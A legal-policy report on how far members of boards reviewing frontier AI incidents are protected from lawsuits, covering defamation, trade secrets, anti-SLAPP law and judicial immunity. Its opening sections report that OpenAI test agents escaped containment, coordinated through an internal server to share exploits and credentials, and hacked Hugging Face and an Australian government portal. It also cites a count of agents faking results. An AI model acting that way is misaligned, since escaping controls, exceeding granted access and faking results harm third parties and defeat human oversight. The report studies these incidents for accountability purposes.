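# Legal protection for members of bodies that review frontier AI incidents

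## Bodies that review AI incidents and the kinds of legal protection

An incident review body is a board, panel or inquiry that works out what happened when something went wrong and publishes its findings. Air accident investigators are the familiar example. Their reports can cost a company money and end a person's career, so the law has had to decide when the people a report blames may sue the people who wrote it. Judges have almost complete protection from such suits, while a consultant who writes a critical report for a private client has much less. Members of a board that reviews incidents with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would have a level of protection somewhere between the two, but most of the people now designing such boards have not said how much.

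"Members" here means the people who sit on a review body and share responsibility for its findings, not its staff, witnesses or outside contractors. They need enough protection to publish an unwelcome finding, but a person they have wrongly blamed needs some remedy. The question is how far the law can provide both, and by which rules.

### Two breaches in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate test questions had turned an internal software server into a message board, where they traded exploits and login credentials. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. Fortune's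 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on July 20.

A review body would also have to ask who knew what and when. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand that the board existed or what the agents' messages meant, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI was writing about itself, but if an outside board had written that a particular manager saw the warning and let the tests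 continue, the manager would have had a motive to sue, and perhaps a good case if the board was wrong.

No outside board existed to write a report on the breach. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the breach, it announced a review with external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separately investigated the models' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI set the terms of this investigation. The investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of the engagement, but Redwood Research explains that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The redactions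 seem to have done little damage, as the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

In the other case, OpenAI agents breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency, in June. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and that, according to the Australian prime minister, the company gave notice only on September 10, in a message to a general government inbox.

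Calls for more formal investigations soon followed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the Hugging Face breach to show gaps in the current rules. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. Kara recommends requiring such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and setting rules on what data developers must preserve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. METR had by then documented 44 incidents of agents acting against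 their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (December 2, 2026) describes plans by Democrats in Congress to investigate AI firms over the hacks, and Republican complaints that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its would-be successors

Until early 2025, the United States had a board that reviewed incidents in a related field, cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and it began work in 2022. By January 2024, when the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held the hearing recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the board had completed two reviews and was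 working on a third, about cloud computing. The completed reviews covered a flaw in Log4j, open-source software used worldwide, and a criminal group that extorted well-known businesses.

That cloud review is the nearest precedent for a damaging AI report. In 2023, Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud systems and read US government email. The board attributed the breach to "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, treat the episode as a success because Microsoft took responsibility and said it was working to adopt all 16 of the recommendations addressed to it. The episode is weaker evidence about legal protection. Microsoft accepted the findings and so had no reason to sue, which means the case reveals little about what the board's members would have faced if Microsoft had fought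 them.

Egan and Nie also list the board's weaknesses, which were limited resources, part-time members and no power of subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testify). At the Senate hearing, Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, criticised the board's membership. She said that if the transport board worked the same way, the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Airlines revenue executive would investigate air crashes. She opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it then stood, because industry members might appear to use it against competitors and officials might appear to use it to regulate indirectly. She thought an independent board should have that power. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued, however, that a board whose members had no potential conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it examined. Herr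 preferred a full-time core of members, with substitutes for those who must step aside.

Conflicts of interest matter in lawsuits as well as for credibility. Several of the legal protections available to members no longer apply if a plaintiff proves an improper motive, and a member whose employer competes with the company under review is easy to accuse of one.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, the board's parent department, proposed establishing it in statute. The department's draft, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), provided for up to 20 standing members, split almost evenly between officials and outsiders. The outsiders would have served unpaid, in a personal capacity, for two-year terms. The board could have issued subpoenas, but only after a two-thirds vote in which the outside members took no part, which at least partly addresses the worry about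 competitors. Congress did not enact the bill, and the Trump administration dissolved the board in early 2025 as part of a wider drive against "the misuse of resources".

Although the board no longer exists, its model influenced the design of Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, which Egan and Nie describe as an independent body for no-fault investigation of major cyber incidents. They propose an AI Security Review Board for the United States, which has not been created. It would have dedicated funding, full-time expert staff and the subpoena power that the earlier US board lacked.

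Three bills from the second half of 2026 are further along, though none is law. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as S. 5061 and its status as introduced. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which, according to ExecutiveGov, would run a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting near misses. In the House, Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres have introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine describes the act's National Cyber and AI Investigations Board as part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the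 federal agency for civilian cyber defense.

| Body and status | Members | Powers | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022 to early 2025) | Part-time, from federal agencies and private companies | Voluntary cooperation only; no subpoena | Reports with findings and recommendations | Egan and Nie |
| Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board (established) | Independent of those under review | No-fault investigation | Post-incident reviews | Egan and Nie |
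| AI Security Review Board (proposed February 2026) | Full-time, from government, industry and civil society | Subpoena | Public findings | Egan and Nie |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (bill, July 2026) | Chosen by five federal officials, plus outside experts, some from AI developers; terms of up to three years, renewable once | Sets evaluation methods; does not investigate incidents | Evaluation process and best practices | U.S. Senate |
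| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (bill, September 2026) | Five, named by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years; at most three from one party | Subpoena; no regulatory role | Public reports with facts and recommendations | Johnson; ExecutiveGov |
| National Cyber and AI Investigations Board (bill, November 2026) | Under membership and conflict rules in the bill | Opens a review by majority vote; no enforcement power | Root causes and recommendations | Infosecurity Magazine |

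### Advising, investigating and deciding

Courts often apply a functional test, under which legal protection depends on the task a person performs, regardless of their title. The names of these bodies are a poor guide to their work, so three tasks need to be distinguished.

Advising means giving general recommendations about how an industry should behave. Warner's board would do this by developing evaluations and best practices. Work of this kind, such as a standard format for technical documentation, is unlikely to defame anyone. Investigating means establishing the facts of a particular event, which can damage the reputations of those involved. The bodies in the other two bills, Egan and Nie's proposed body and the Australian board all fall into this category. So did the Cyber Safety Review Board, even though it issued its reports as advice. Deciding means fixing someone's rights or imposing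 a penalty, as courts and many tribunals do. None of the six bodies would do this.

The Warner bill assigns investigative work to NIST's director rather than the board. The director would review voluntary reports of AI incidents, identify their causes (including how the operator used the system) and publish them in a database. The entries would have to keep affected parties anonymous unless they agreed to be named, and the director would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. The person most exposed to an angry developer would therefore be the director, a senior federal official, rather than a board member.

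Sponsors of the investigating boards stress that the boards would not judge anyone. Markey's bill says its board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability". This promise makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but it may weaken a member's claim to be quasi-judicial. A quasi-judicial body sits outside the courts, but its task and procedure are close enough to a court's to earn a court's protection. The boards' findings could still do harm, because a statement about cause can ruin a reputation as thoroughly as a verdict. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not penalize Microsoft either, but its finding was severe.

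Press accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on what its liability provision does. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, which limits what the board may decide. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that no one would face liability based on the findings, which would be a much larger benefit to the companies under review. Under either reading, the provision would not stop a company from suing a board member.

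### Immunity, privilege and what each protects

Suppose a board reports that a named safety manager at an AI developer saw an agent leave its test environment and did nothing. The manager denies this and sues.

A review body member who is sued might claim an immunity, a rule that prevents a suit or a finding of liability because of the role in which the person acted. Depending on its terms, an immunity can cover claims for careless investigation as well as defamation (damage to reputation by a false statement). The member might instead claim a privilege, which in defamation law is a defense that protects a damaging statement because of the occasion on which it was made, such as the publication of an official report. If the plaintiff alleges negligence instead of defamation, an immunity may still end the case, but a privilege confined to defamation will not.

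Either kind of protection can be absolute or qualified. Absolute protection holds even if the manager can prove that the member knew the finding was false. The member loses qualified protection if the manager proves malice, bad faith or some other fault that the rule names. The meaning of malice varies by country. In the qualified privilege of England and other Commonwealth countries, it means that the speaker did not honestly believe the statement or had a dominant improper motive. Under the American test of "actual malice", motive is irrelevant, and the speaker must have known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A member who disliked the manager but believed the whole report could therefore lose qualified protection in England but keep it under the American test.

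Much of the value of absolute protection is that a judge can often dismiss the case at the start, because the member's state of mind is irrelevant. Under a qualified rule, the manager who is suing may get to see the member's emails and question the member under oath before the court decides whether there was malice. An indemnity is a promise by a government, company or insurer to pay a member's legal costs and damages, but it doesn't stop the lawsuit.

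The protections described so far cover the member. Lawmakers also protect the report and the informant, and people regularly confuse the three. The other two protections were not designed for a member who is sued, such as the one the safety manager has sued. An evidence bar protects the report by preventing litigants from using it, or an investigator's testimony, in a lawsuit. If customers of Hugging Face sued OpenAI, such a bar could keep a board's findings out of the trial. Informant protection covers the engineer or company that hands over logs and internal messages, so that cooperation does not itself create a new claim or contribute to an enforcement action.

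The 2023 Homeland Security draft is the only American text among these with all three kinds of protection. It treated outside members as federal employees under tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation), barred use of the report in damages suits over the matters it discussed, and ruled out claims against anyone for voluntarily providing documents. The informant's protections did not cover material that the board had to subpoena, which gave companies a reason to cooperate early.

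Later proposals concentrate on protecting those who provide information. Egan and Nie discuss liability for companies that share information about attacks, and ask Congress for a long-term renewal of a 2015 statute that shields them. Kara proposes safe harbors to encourage developers to report early and candidly. John Miller, who spoke at the 2024 hearing for a trade association of 80 technology companies, wanted material held by the board kept out of litigation and regulatory proceedings, whether or not a company had volunteered it. These proposals are sensible because a board will find out very little if nobody talks to it, but they do not protect a member who has published the board's findings.

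There is much less on legal protection for the members themselves. Egan and Nie's article does not discuss suits against them. Johnson's account of the Markey bill covers appointments, subpoenas and the disclaimer of fault, and Infosecurity Magazine's account of the ROOT CAUSE Act covers governance and the protection of sensitive material, but neither mentions legal protection for members. The section of the Warner bill that creates the Risk Board has no clause on members' liability. Members may still be protected, because general federal law already protects government employees from many suits over their work. Protection is less certain for outside experts. The Warner bill requires the appointment of people who are not federal officers or employees, and the section that creates the board does not settle whether they would count as employees if sued.

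## What members can be sued for, and in which courts

A member who signs a report on an AI incident could face at least six kinds of claim. A safety manager wrongly accused in the report would most likely sue for defamation. The developer could also sue over lost customers, exposed secrets and mishandled models. Even without special immunity, anyone who publishes a damaging report has some defenses under ordinary law. These defenses are strong against defamation claims, at least in the United States, but weaker against some of the others. A member who relies on them will usually still have to pay a lawyer.

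### Defamation

Under American law, the manager must prove that a member communicated a false and defamatory statement about the manager to someone else, without a privilege, and was at least negligent about whether it was true. In some cases the manager must also prove financial loss. Posting a finding on a public website counts as communication, and so does emailing a draft to a reporter. A press interview is a separate publication, and a privilege that covers the official report may not extend to it. The manager can sue any or all of the members who approved the report.

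The manager has less to prove in England. The manager must show that the statement refers to them, that the member published it and, under the Defamation Act 2013, that it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. A company must show serious financial loss. The member then has to prove that the statement was substantially true, rather than the manager or company having to prove it false. Attributing the statement to someone else is not usually a defence, so if the report repeats an engineer's accusation against the manager, the member generally has to prove the accusation itself, not just that the engineer made it.

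Truth is a complete defense in both countries, but a review body may have trouble proving what it knows. The proof may be in logs the developer supplied in confidence, or depend on a witness to whom the body promised anonymity.

Opinions have more protection than statements of fact. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it if it implies facts that can be proved false. "The manager read the alert and closed it" is a statement of fact, while "The company's safety culture was inadequate" is closer to opinion, particularly if the report sets out the facts behind it. The English defense of honest opinion requires the statement to indicate its basis, and it fails if the member did not hold the view. A finding that the manager's inaction caused the breach is harder to classify because it is an expert's inference that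 might be disproved by the logs.

The main American protection for critics dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 from the newspaper over a civil rights advertisement that contained minor errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award and held that public officials suing over their official conduct must prove with "convincing clarity" that the defendant acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Later cases extended the rule to public figures. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) the court defined recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, so a board that was careless but believed its own report would win.

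A frontier developer would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about the safety of its own models, although American courts have no uniform rule for companies. A mid-level manager there might well count as a private person. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let a private person recover for actual injury by proving only negligence, and under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a speaker cannot make someone a public figure by defaming them. *Sullivan* therefore gives members the least protection against suits by private people, whom a mistaken finding is likely to hurt most.

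England has no equivalent of the *Sullivan* rule, but the 2013 Act protects a member who reasonably believed that publishing a statement on a matter of public interest was in the public interest, even if the statement turns out to be wrong. To decide whether the belief was reasonable, a court will look at what the member did to check the facts and whether the manager had a chance to respond. Qualified privilege is a separate defense.

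### Lost business

Injurious falsehood, also known as trade libel or business disparagement, covers false statements that damage a company's economic interests. A published finding that a model leaks its users' data could lead to such a claim. In the United States, the developer must generally prove that the statement was false, that the member made it with actual malice, and that it caused financial loss. The English version, malicious falsehood, also requires falsity and malice, so the claim is a limited threat in either country to members who believe what they write. An English claimant need not prove actual loss if a written statement was likely to cause it, but the UK Supreme Court held in *George v Cannell* (2024) that a claimant who lost no money receives only nominal damages.

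If customers left after reading the report, the developer might sue a member for interference with its contracts. In an American court, the developer would typically have to show that the member knew of a valid contract and intentionally and improperly induced the customer to break it, and that the breach caused a loss. A related claim covers business the developer expected but had not yet secured. In England, inducing a breach of contract also requires knowledge, intention and an actual breach, so the developer has no such claim if a customer lawfully cancels a subscription. Publishing a finding would rarely satisfy these tests on its own. Urging hospitals in a press interview to break their contracts would come closer to satisfying them, though many American courts accept that passing on truthful information is not improper interference.

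### Carelessness, secrets and personal data

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. American and English courts are reluctant to hold that the author of a report owes such a duty to the people it criticizes, partly because claimants could then avoid the defenses to defamation. The House of Lords made an exception in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), letting a man sue his former employer over a carelessly written reference. An independent board has no comparable relationship with a manager it criticizes, but a panel that a developer appoints to examine its own staff might.

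Members can also be sued for handling a model carelessly. Investigators may need access to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. If a member saves them on an unsecured laptop and a thief takes them, the developer could sue for negligence, because the member accepted custody of something valuable, and for breach of any confidentiality agreement. Truth and opinion would be irrelevant, because the member published nothing. People whom the thief then attacked with the model would have a harder case, because courts often refuse to hold a careless person liable for a stranger's deliberate crime.

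Truth is no defense to a trade secret claim either. A developer suing under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, that the information was valuable because others did not have it, and that it related to a product or service in interstate commerce. The developer must also show misappropriation, which includes disclosing a secret without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, of a duty to keep it. Publishing a developer's training methods in an appendix could qualify, as could leaking a draft that contains them.

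xAI's failed suit against OpenAI illustrates the importance of knowledge. According to Konduparty (2026), a judge dismissed the case in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's employees knew of any disclosure. A board member would find it harder to plead ignorance, because the developer would normally mark its files as confidential before handing them over.

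In England the traditional claim is breach of confidence. The claimant must show that the information was confidential, that the member received it under a duty of confidence, and that the member used or disclosed it without permission. A court can excuse a disclosure in the public interest, which would help a member who revealed a dangerous flaw more than one who leaked a draft.

Only individuals can bring the last type of claim, which falls under data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a claimant must prove that someone responsible for handling their personal data broke the rules and that this caused damage, which can include distress. Naming the manager inaccurately might support a claim, as might publishing an agent's logs with users' conversations still in them. The defendant would usually be the body, because it decides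 how and why to use the data, but a member who kept a private copy for other purposes could become responsible for that copy. In England, a claimant normally has one year to sue for defamation and six to bring a data protection claim, so someone who misses the first deadline may still be able to bring the second claim. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR.

If the review body is public, the manager might also try a constitutional damages claim, to which officials have a separate good-faith defense.

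### Ending a case early

Legislators have tried to reduce the cost of weak cases with anti-SLAPP laws. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is meant mainly to silence a critic. Under California's law, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The claimant must then show a probability of winning. If the claimant fails, the judge strikes out the claim and the defendant recovers legal fees. In California's state courts, filing the motion usually halts discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents and testimony from the other.

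Most American states have some form of anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one, and the protection can depend on where the claimant files. Federal courts in California apply much of the state's law. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that the Texas law does not apply in federal court, so a claimant there can avoid it by suing in federal rather than state court. Ontario and British Columbia also have anti-SLAPP laws. The UK's 2023 law covers only speech about economic crime, which few AI incidents would involve. A 2024 EU directive provides for early dismissal of manifestly unfounded cases, but only those with a cross-border element.

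Where no such law applies, the *Sullivan* rule can itself make a case expensive. A judge may dismiss the case at the start if the complaint does not plausibly allege actual malice. If it does, the members' beliefs become a question of evidence, and in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) the US Supreme Court refused to bar claimants from asking about a publisher's thoughts and editorial decisions. The manager could therefore demand earlier drafts and notes of the members' disagreements. The English serious-harm test can also prolong a case. *Lachaux v Independent Print* concerned newspaper articles from 2014, and the UK Supreme Court did not settle what the test meant until 2019.

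### Suits and subpoenas against outside critics

There appears to be no public report of anyone suing a member of a cyber or AI incident review body over its findings. This is weak evidence that members are safe from lawsuits, because the Cyber Safety Review Board published only three reviews before its closure, and outside reviews of AI incidents have so far depended on the developer's cooperation. Doctors have sued colleagues who reviewed their work, so membership of a review panel does not in itself deter lawsuits. The closest evidence from the technology industry concerns companies and their outside critics.

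X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023 after the nonprofit reported that X had failed to remove racist, homophobic and antisemitic posts by paying subscribers. According to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*, X alleged that the researchers had broken its terms of service by scraping (automatically collecting) posts, and had violated a computer hacking law. X did not claim defamation. It said that the breach cost thousands of dollars to investigate and that the resulting reports cost it tens of millions in advertising. X said it was concerned about data security and was only enforcing the researchers' promises.

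In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Breyer granted the center's motion to dismiss and strike on March 25. According to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses lawsuit by X against nonprofit anti-hate speech organization* (2024), he applied California's anti-SLAPP law because the state-law claims arose from newsgathering and writing. X had not shown losses that came directly from the scraping, because the damages it sought came from advertisers' reactions to what the center published.

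X appealed. In its reply brief, summarized in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X accuses the judge of turning ordinary contract and interference claims into a defamation claim that it had never made. Civil liberties groups argue in their own brief that courts should not enforce an anti-scraping term when a company is using it to get around the high standard for defamation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACLU, Knight Institute and Digital Rights Groups Support Nonprofit in Lawsuit*. The appeal judges seemed skeptical of X's case at the September 30, 2026 hearing, Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December, more than three years after X sued.

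The dispute over the form of the claim matters for AI review bodies because their investigators would often work under a developer's terms of access. If X's argument succeeded, a developer that could not prove a finding false might still seek damages by showing that investigators broke those terms.

X's other suit has gone further. In November 2023 the watchdog Media Matters for America reported that ads for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and X sued it in federal court in Texas that month. According to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*, X alleges that the group "knowingly and maliciously" manufactured the pairings and presented them as typical of what users see, to drive advertisers away. That would be a serious complaint if X could prove it. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous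 SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024), which is openly hostile to the suit, calls the refusal in effect a victory for Musk, whatever happens later.

The parties were still fighting over documents in 2026. In April the judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026). Discovery can also help a defendant. *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July the judge ordered X to produce formerly public posts that it had deleted, though not those that users had removed themselves. Media Matters wanted the deleted posts to show that X knew, or should have known, what the accounts were posting. By the end of 2025 Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the fight, according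 to *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

In 2025, while Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticized the conversion, but it did not sue them. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits disclosed receiving subpoenas. They included the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, and Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53.

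In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi reproduces the nine requests to Encode. Several concern links with Musk or Meta. Others are for the identity of every funder and all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, objected to handing over private communications and says OpenAI never replied.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas routine in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. Kwon also said that lawyers normally request "all" documents first and then negotiate. OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary says the aim was to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in rival companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates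 with subpoenas* reports that Calvin regards the litigation as a pretext for intimidating critics.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's involvement, but that does not explain why it needed every document about SB 53. The court also had doubts about how much OpenAI was asking for. Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery, for the time being, into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta played in it. OpenAI later won the trial against Musk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that another judge then ordered OpenAI to give testimony from that case to its opponents in separate copyright litigation. A review body member's testimony in one dispute could likewise be disclosed in another.

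The subpoenas burdened even groups that handed over little. According to Field, free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the OpenAI dispute. A member who expects to rely on private insurance should therefore arrange it before a controversy begins. Immunity from lawsuits would not necessarily have helped, because people can be subpoenaed without being sued.

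These cases show that some technology companies will sue critics, but not how likely a developer is to sue an official board. X, which filed two suits, has an unusually combative owner, and all the targets were private groups. A developer that sued a government-backed board would also risk antagonizing its regulators. The risk of being sued is probably greater for members of private panels, and for anyone whose finding threatens a large contract or an executive's career.

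### Where a claimant can sue

People around the world would read a report on a major AI incident, so a claimant may have several courts to choose from. In the United States, a court needs more than local access to a web page to have jurisdiction over a defendant from elsewhere. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let a Californian entertainer sue two Florida journalists in California because their story drew on Californian sources and concerned her activities there. Board members in Washington who investigated events at a San Francisco developer could probably be sued in California too.

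Australian courts treat an online statement as published where somebody downloads and reads it. The High Court applied that rule in *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), letting a Melbourne businessman sue in Australia over an article on a server in New Jersey. If an American board wrongly blamed an official at Services Australia for the June breach of its statistics portal, the official could plausibly sue at home. Suing in England is harder, because under the Defamation Act 2013 a court cannot hear a defamation claim against someone who lives outside the UK unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it. In the EU, a person or company can sue an EU-based defendant for all the damage from an online statement in the country where the claimant's interests are centered. Each country's own rules generally govern claims against defendants based outside the EU, but individuals can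 bring GDPR claims where they live.

X's campaign against Media Matters shows how expensive it can be to defend suits in several courts at once. X sued over the same report in Texas, Ireland and Singapore. Its terms of service required disputes to go to courts in San Francisco, and MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules* reports that a Californian judge relied on this clause to stop the Irish case in April 2025. Three appeal judges lifted that order on December 19 in the Ninth Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. X Corp* (2025). They held, in a decision that sets no precedent, that Media Matters had given up its right to rely on the clause, because it had known about the clause from the beginning but had litigated in Ireland for more than a year without invoking it, while both sides filed hundreds of pages of evidence. A review body could put a similar clause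 in its access agreement with a developer, but its members would need to invoke it as soon as they were sued abroad. The clause would not normally bind a manager who never signed the agreement.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 gives American members further protection. It allows US courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign court had jurisdiction by American constitutional standards and either the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does or an American court would also have found the defendant liable. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court relied on the Act when it refused to enforce a Nova Scotia judgment against a blogger in Mississippi. Americans can also ask a US court to declare a foreign defamation judgment against them unenforceable, and defendants who defeat an attempt to enforce one normally recover their legal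 fees for the enforcement proceedings.

The Act does not stop the foreign case or pay for the defense abroad. A claimant who wins can still collect from a member's bank account or house outside the United States, so the Act does little for a British or Australian member with no American assets. Its definition of defamation includes similar claims that speech was false or harmed a reputation, so it probably covers malicious falsehood. It probably does not cover a judgment for revealing trade secrets or losing model weights. Whether it covers a data protection judgment could depend on whether the complaint was about a false statement or careless handling of the data.

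## Absolute immunity for judges, tribunals and public inquiries

A litigant can almost never win damages from a judge over a ruling, even by proving that the judge ruled out of spite. Courts have extended this absolute immunity to some people who are not judges, but seldom to people who only investigate and report. Several legislatures have therefore given it to public inquiries by statute.

### Why judges are immune

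In the leading American case, *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), the Supreme Court held that a judge was immune from suit even if he had acted maliciously. Joseph Bradley had defended John Surratt, whom prosecutors accused of conspiring to murder President Lincoln. The trial judge, George Fisher, barred Bradley from practicing in the court, saying that Bradley had threatened him, and Bradley sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the reasoning in *Butz v. Economou* (1978). Trials put money, liberty and reputation at stake, and at least one side loses. Losers will accept as the explanation "anything but the soundness of the decision", and the more certain they are that they were right, the more readily they suspect the judge's motives. If alleging malice were enough for a suit against a judge to proceed, losing litigants would routinely allege it. An honest judge would win most of these suits but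 would have to defend against all of them, and would have a reason to favor whichever side seemed more likely to sue.

English law takes the same position. In *Anderson v Gorrie* (1895), a jury found that a colonial judge in Trinidad had acted oppressively and maliciously, but the Court of Appeal ruled that nobody could sue him for it.

The immunity covers only judicial acts, though the courts interpret that term broadly. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's petition to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter, with no hearing and no notice to the girl. The Supreme Court held him immune because ruling on petitions was part of a judge's work and no law clearly put this one outside his jurisdiction. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), however, it refused absolute immunity to a judge who had fired a probation officer, because he had acted as an employer. Immunity from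 damages does not prevent an appeal, removal from office or a prosecution for bribery, and it does not always excuse a judge from testifying. In *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980), the Supreme Court let a suit continue against people accused of bribing a judge, and accepted that the judge might have to testify even though he was immune himself.

### The American functional test

Arthur Economou ran a company that dealt in commodity futures. The Department of Agriculture brought proceedings to suspend or revoke the company's registration, and a court overturned the resulting order. Economou sued the officials for $32 million, from the secretary of agriculture to the lawyer who had presented the case, alleging that they had violated his constitutional rights.

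The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that most executive officials have only qualified immunity from constitutional claims, but that those who decide cases inside an agency have absolute immunity. It reasoned that judges have absolute immunity "because of the special nature of their responsibilities" and not because they belong to the judicial branch. A federal hearing examiner (now called an administrative law judge) does similar work, issuing subpoenas, ruling on evidence and deciding or recommending the outcome. To keep examiners independent, federal law requires agencies to assign them cases in rotation where practicable, allows their removal only for good cause, and bars them from discussing disputed facts privately with one side. The accused person can present evidence and challenge the result in court. The four justices who dissented from other parts of the ruling agreed with this one.

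The court gave the same immunity to officials who decide to start or continue such a proceeding and to agency lawyers who present evidence in it. It expected companies with millions at stake to fight back, and thought the proceeding itself gave them a fair way to do so. Economou's success in overturning the order supported this view. The department had also issued a press release about him, and the court did not decide whether a privilege covered it. An AI board that announces its findings at a press conference would face the same uncertainty.

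Seven years later, writing for the majority in *Cleavinger v. Saxner*, Blackmun (1985) turned these considerations into a list of six factors that help to show whether an official deserves absolute immunity: the need to work without harassment or intimidation, safeguards that make damages suits less necessary, insulation from political influence, the importance of precedent, an adversarial process, and the correction of errors on appeal. The list is not exhaustive, and the court did not assign weights to the factors.

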